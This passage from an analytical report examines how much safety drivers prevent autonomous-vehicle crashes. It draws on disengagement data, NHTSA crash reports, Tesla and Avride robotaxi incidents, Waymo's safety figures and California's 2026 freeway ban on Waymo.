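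Even so, the simulation shows that a company's choices partly determine how much depends on the human. If the 20 variations were equally likely, the probability of a crash without the driver's intervention would have been about 0.15 with Volvo's braking active, compared with 1 when it was switched off. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving. This would have reduced the number of crash-preventing takeovers even if Uber's own software had not improved.

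Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining driver more to do and removed another safeguard. Uber rarely reviewed footage from the driver-facing camera to check on its drivers. This driver's record gave Uber no reason to expect that she would fail. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

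Inattentive safety drivers can make a disengagement rate look better, as can drivers who deliberately hold back from taking over. In Tempe, the driver touched the wheel a fiftieth of a second before impact, which counts as a takeover under the usual definition. There would have been no takeover to count if she had kept watching her phone.

Uber collected information about takeovers that California never asked for. After each takeover, the driver could press one of two buttons on a tablet in the car, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation or "Autonomy" for odd but harmless behaviour by the system. Including these labels in the California reports would have given readers a first way to sort the entries, although the labels would have depended on each driver's judgement.

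### Did the takeover contribute to the crash?

Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The takeover led directly to that collision, but it may also have prevented a much worse head-on one. A count of prevented crashes would subtract one from the other and get zero, despite the difference in severity.

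*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) tabulates all 26 crashes that companies reported in the state from September 2014 to March 2017. Sixteen happened in autonomous mode, four in manual driving and six after the safety driver had disengaged the system. The paper attributes five of those six to another vehicle's manoeuvres, and the sixth, in which a Cruise car hit a stopped vehicle in January 2016, to both the operator's decision and the system's prediction.

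The test car was moving in all six crashes that followed a takeover, but it was standing still in 11 of the 16 crashes in autonomous mode. This fits Waymo's Phoenix data, where safety drivers could do little about a vehicle approaching a stopped car from behind.

Mode labels can hide crashes that happen just after a takeover. In the larger California dataset that Sinha and colleagues compiled, which runs to March 2020, 54 percent of the crashes happened in autonomous mode and the rest in conventional mode. A crash like Waymo's 2018 motorcycle collision in Mountain View, which came just after a takeover, can be counted as conventional, like a crash on a fully manual drive.

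Federal data deal with this better. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,493 such crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, used the same crashes and warned that the statistics were descriptive and made no claims about safety. In three common types of crash, the automated car was the one that struck the other vehicle this often:

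| Type of crash | Safety driver aboard, system still engaged | Safety driver had intentionally disengaged | No safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0 of 156 | 6 of 21 | 6 of 262 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 of 30 | 8 of 24 | 8 of 242 |
| Reversing | 1 of 19 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 168 |
| **Total** | **2 of 205 (1%)** | **16 of 53 (30%)** | **19 of 672 (3%)** |

The difference between 1 percent and 30 percent is far too large to be chance. Safety drivers might cause crashes when they take over, but good reactions by drivers could produce the same pattern. Suppose a test car approaches stopped traffic too fast. If the safety driver brakes too late, the crash goes into the second column. It goes into the first column only if the driver does nothing, and trained drivers nearly always do something. Crashes in which the test car hits someone will therefore mostly be in the second column,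 whether the driver took over and failed to prevent the crash or caused it by taking over.

Crash descriptions sometimes help to distinguish takeovers that merely failed to prevent a crash from those that contributed to one. In one description that Espeland quotes, a test car stopped in a car park because another vehicle was reversing towards it. The operator took over and reversed too, but the other vehicle still hit the front of the test car. The takeover probably did not contribute to that crash. In another federal report, republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a car operated by the robotaxi company Avride had stopped on a crosswalk in Austin in February 2026 because traffic was blocking the junction. The operator disengaged and began to reverse, and a collision followed at about 1 mph. This takeover probably did contribute, because the car had been stationary. To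 settle such cases, companies would have to replay each crash without the takeover, and they have not published replays for the federal reports.

### Robotaxis with a monitor aboard

Some companies now carry paying passengers while an employee watches the car. Their reports show how often crashes still happen with the employee aboard, but not how many the employee prevents.

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. It had reported 14 crashes after about eight months, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). For most of that time the public could learn very little from the number. Tesla had marked every crash description as confidential business information, which no other operator did. It removed the redactions in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals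 what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* then listed all the crashes up to March 2026:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the stopped or barely moving Tesla | 7 |
| The automated system hit a chain, trailer hitch, pole, kerb or parked truck | 5 |
| A remote operator took over and hit something | 2 |
| Other (a dog, a reversing car, a punctured tyre) | 3 |

A monitor could have done little about most of the first seven. The next five look more like missed takeovers, because the obstacles were stationary and the Tesla was moving slowly in four of the cases. It hit the chain at 6 mph, for example. At that speed, a person who took one second to react and then braked moderately would need about 3.5 metres to stop. The monitor may not have noticed the chain, or may have trusted the car to detect it. The descriptions Electrek published don't include where the monitor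 was sitting or whether they could reach the brakes.

In the two crashes with a remote operator, the car had stopped and the monitor had asked for help. The remote operator then drove one car into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade. A stationary car was unlikely to hit either obstacle, so p was close to zero and each takeover counts as roughly minus one prevented crash.

Tesla has since begun running cars without monitors. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two crashes from mid-June to mid-July 2026. In both, another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Two crashes, without the mileage, are not enough to tell whether removing the monitors made any difference.

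Avride's cars crashed even with safety operators in the driver's seat. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects. Jones (2026) writes in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one of the crash reports mentioned a safety operator trying to intervene. The other operators may not have reacted, or the company may have left their reactions out of the reports.

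Avride recalled the software in 223 cars in August. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company acknowledged that sudden sideways movements could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Suppose a neighbouring car is one metre away and the test car drifts towards it at one metre per second. A driver who responds in 0.83 seconds, the average for Google's and Mercedes-Benz's test drivers after an alarm, has less than a fifth of a second left to correct the steering, so even full attention would not make the driver a reliable safeguard against this kind of error.

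Avride had already restricted the cars' lane changes through software updates between January and April 2026 and was now adding a collision warning for the operator. Its safety team had identified the problem by reviewing the crashes alongside disengagement data and records of near-misses. Disengagements can therefore be useful evidence about a specific danger when engineers have the recordings and can compare them with crashes and near-misses.

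### Waymo's record with nobody to take over

In Wiacek's data, cars without a safety driver accounted for 5 percent of light-vehicle crashes in the second half of 2021 and 89 percent in the first half of 2025. The increase mostly reflects growth in driverless driving, so it doesn't show that removing safety drivers made the cars more dangerous. A useful comparison would have to account for the miles driven with and without a safety driver.

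Waymo has by far the largest record. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
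| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figures for serious injuries imply about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, allowing for chance alone. Waymo has not driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths.

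Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and state estimates of miles driven, and they cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy central districts have more crashes per mile. It publishes the list of crashes and the mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

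Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

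The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo defends this as a comparison with actual traffic, and acknowledges that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. If such drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs. The reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82 percent as for injury crashes, and airbags deploy even in an empty Waymo. This addresses the objection that a robotaxi between trips has nobody inside to get hurt. The data don't cover snow or adjust for the time of day.

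None of this compares a driverless Waymo with the same car with a safety driver aboard. But safety drivers could not have prevented more injury crashes than the driverless cars had, which was about 180, or one every 1.5 million miles. Of these, 88 were rear-end crashes, a type that safety drivers in Phoenix had rarely prevented. If safety drivers had prevented every injury crash except the rear-end ones, they would have prevented one about every 2.9 million miles.

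The mix of crashes has also changed. Around Phoenix in 2019, safety drivers prevented nearly all the contacts with crossing and turning vehicles that Waymo's replays predicted. The driverless cars have had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the human benchmark. Waymo's software now seems to handle very well the kind of situation in which safety drivers were once most needed.

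### The selection problem

Waymo's driverless crash record can't show that the earlier safety drivers were unnecessary, because Waymo did not remove them at random. A company removes the safety driver when it judges that the software is ready, and only on roads where it expects the software to drive safely.

Suppose a company's software, without a safety driver, would crash once every million miles on familiar city streets and ten times every million miles on freeways. The company removes safety drivers on the streets and keeps them on the freeways, where they prevent every crash. A reader who applied the driverless crash rate from the streets to the freeway tests would conclude that safety drivers there prevented one crash per million miles instead of ten.

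The software has also changed. Waymo's replays of its Phoenix driving, mostly from 2019, imply about 1.3 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles had nobody taken over. Its driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.30 per million miles. Better software could explain the difference, but so could replays that overestimated crashes or a different mix of streets. If the software is the reason, the operators were needed in 2019, and the later record shows only that Waymo fixed the problems. Waymo pools all its software versions in these figures, so readers can't track any improvement from one release to the next.

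California's rules build this selection into the permits. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can deploy, with at least 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, because if safety drivers prevent a contact every 226,000 miles, as they did around Phoenix, a company has about an 80 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without the driver having to prevent one. So the decision to remove the driver depends mainly on the company's evidence and on the regulator's ability to check it.

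A company could avoid the selection problem by putting safety drivers in randomly chosen cars of a fleet that already drives without them, with the same software on the same streets. The difference in crash rates would show how much safety drivers still reduce crashes. If injury crashes were as rare as Waymo's, the trial would need many millions of miles, and no company appears to have published one.

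A system can also be wrongly judged ready, as Cruise's was before the company lost its driverless permits in 2023. In 2026, California decided that Waymo's cars were not ready for one type of road.

### California's freeway order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, a state spokesperson said in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car slows or holds back all the vehicles behind it. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering work zones with people and equipment present.

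Six Waymo cars in Phoenix had already driven past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway work zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, according to Neowin. Seven more entered work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards in some cases and had failed to recognise the work zone in others. Waymo paused freeway driving and recalled the software. The DMV also imposed restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents, but cars entered a closure again in November.

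The order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore appears free to test on freeways with a safety driver, which would be the obvious way to check a fix.

Waymo responded by stopping freeway rides throughout the United States. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that both the state's restriction and the national pause were in force as of 18 November. The DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Rides on ordinary streets continue.

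Waymo's crash figures leave out freeways, so the order doesn't contradict them. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody wouldn't have counted as a crash anyway. But a road worker in that lane has far less protection than someone in another vehicle, and a single collision at freeway speed could kill several people. The car on US 101 had nobody in the driver's seat. A safety driver who saw the cones and signs could have steered away or stopped before the car entered the closure.

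### Whether the old filings could have warned of the problem

Waymo's disengagement report for 2016 listed construction as a cause of takeovers, but only seven of its 124 entries concerned construction, weather, emergency vehicles or debris. If each of those causes appeared at least once, construction accounted for at most four entries. Consumer Watchdog later cited Waymo's trouble with construction zones as a reason not to remove safety drivers. A general warning about construction zones was therefore public roughly ten years before the freeway order.

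Nobody could have judged from those entries how serious the problem was, because companies did not have to report how many miles they drove through work zones. Four out of 124 is about 3 percent. That would make takeovers about thirty times as frequent in work zones as elsewhere if work zones made up 0.1 percent of the miles, but less frequent if they made up 5 percent.

A low count could also have meant either that the software handled most closures well or that drivers routinely took over before the car reached one, as Aurora's drivers once did before left turns. If drivers were taking over early, the company would have learned very little about what the software would do at a closure, and it might not have reported the takeovers at all.

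The failure in 2026 was also more specific than "construction", since the cars missed closure signs and drove into closed lanes. Their software was several generations newer than the version Waymo tested in 2016. By then the freeway rides were part of a commercial service, which the disengagement reports did not cover. California had also abolished the reports in April, and their replacements may not cover a car that misreads a sign without malfunctioning.

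The 13 incidents in April and May were a much clearer warning. They involved recent software, the same type of road and the same mistake, and they happened about six months before the cars entered the closure on US 101. But Waymo had already removed the drivers, so the incidents could not have informed that decision. The best evidence for making it would have been recordings of how Waymo's cars approached freeway closures with a trained operator aboard, including takeovers the operators considered routine. Waymo may have had such recordings, but California's rules did not require it to publish them.
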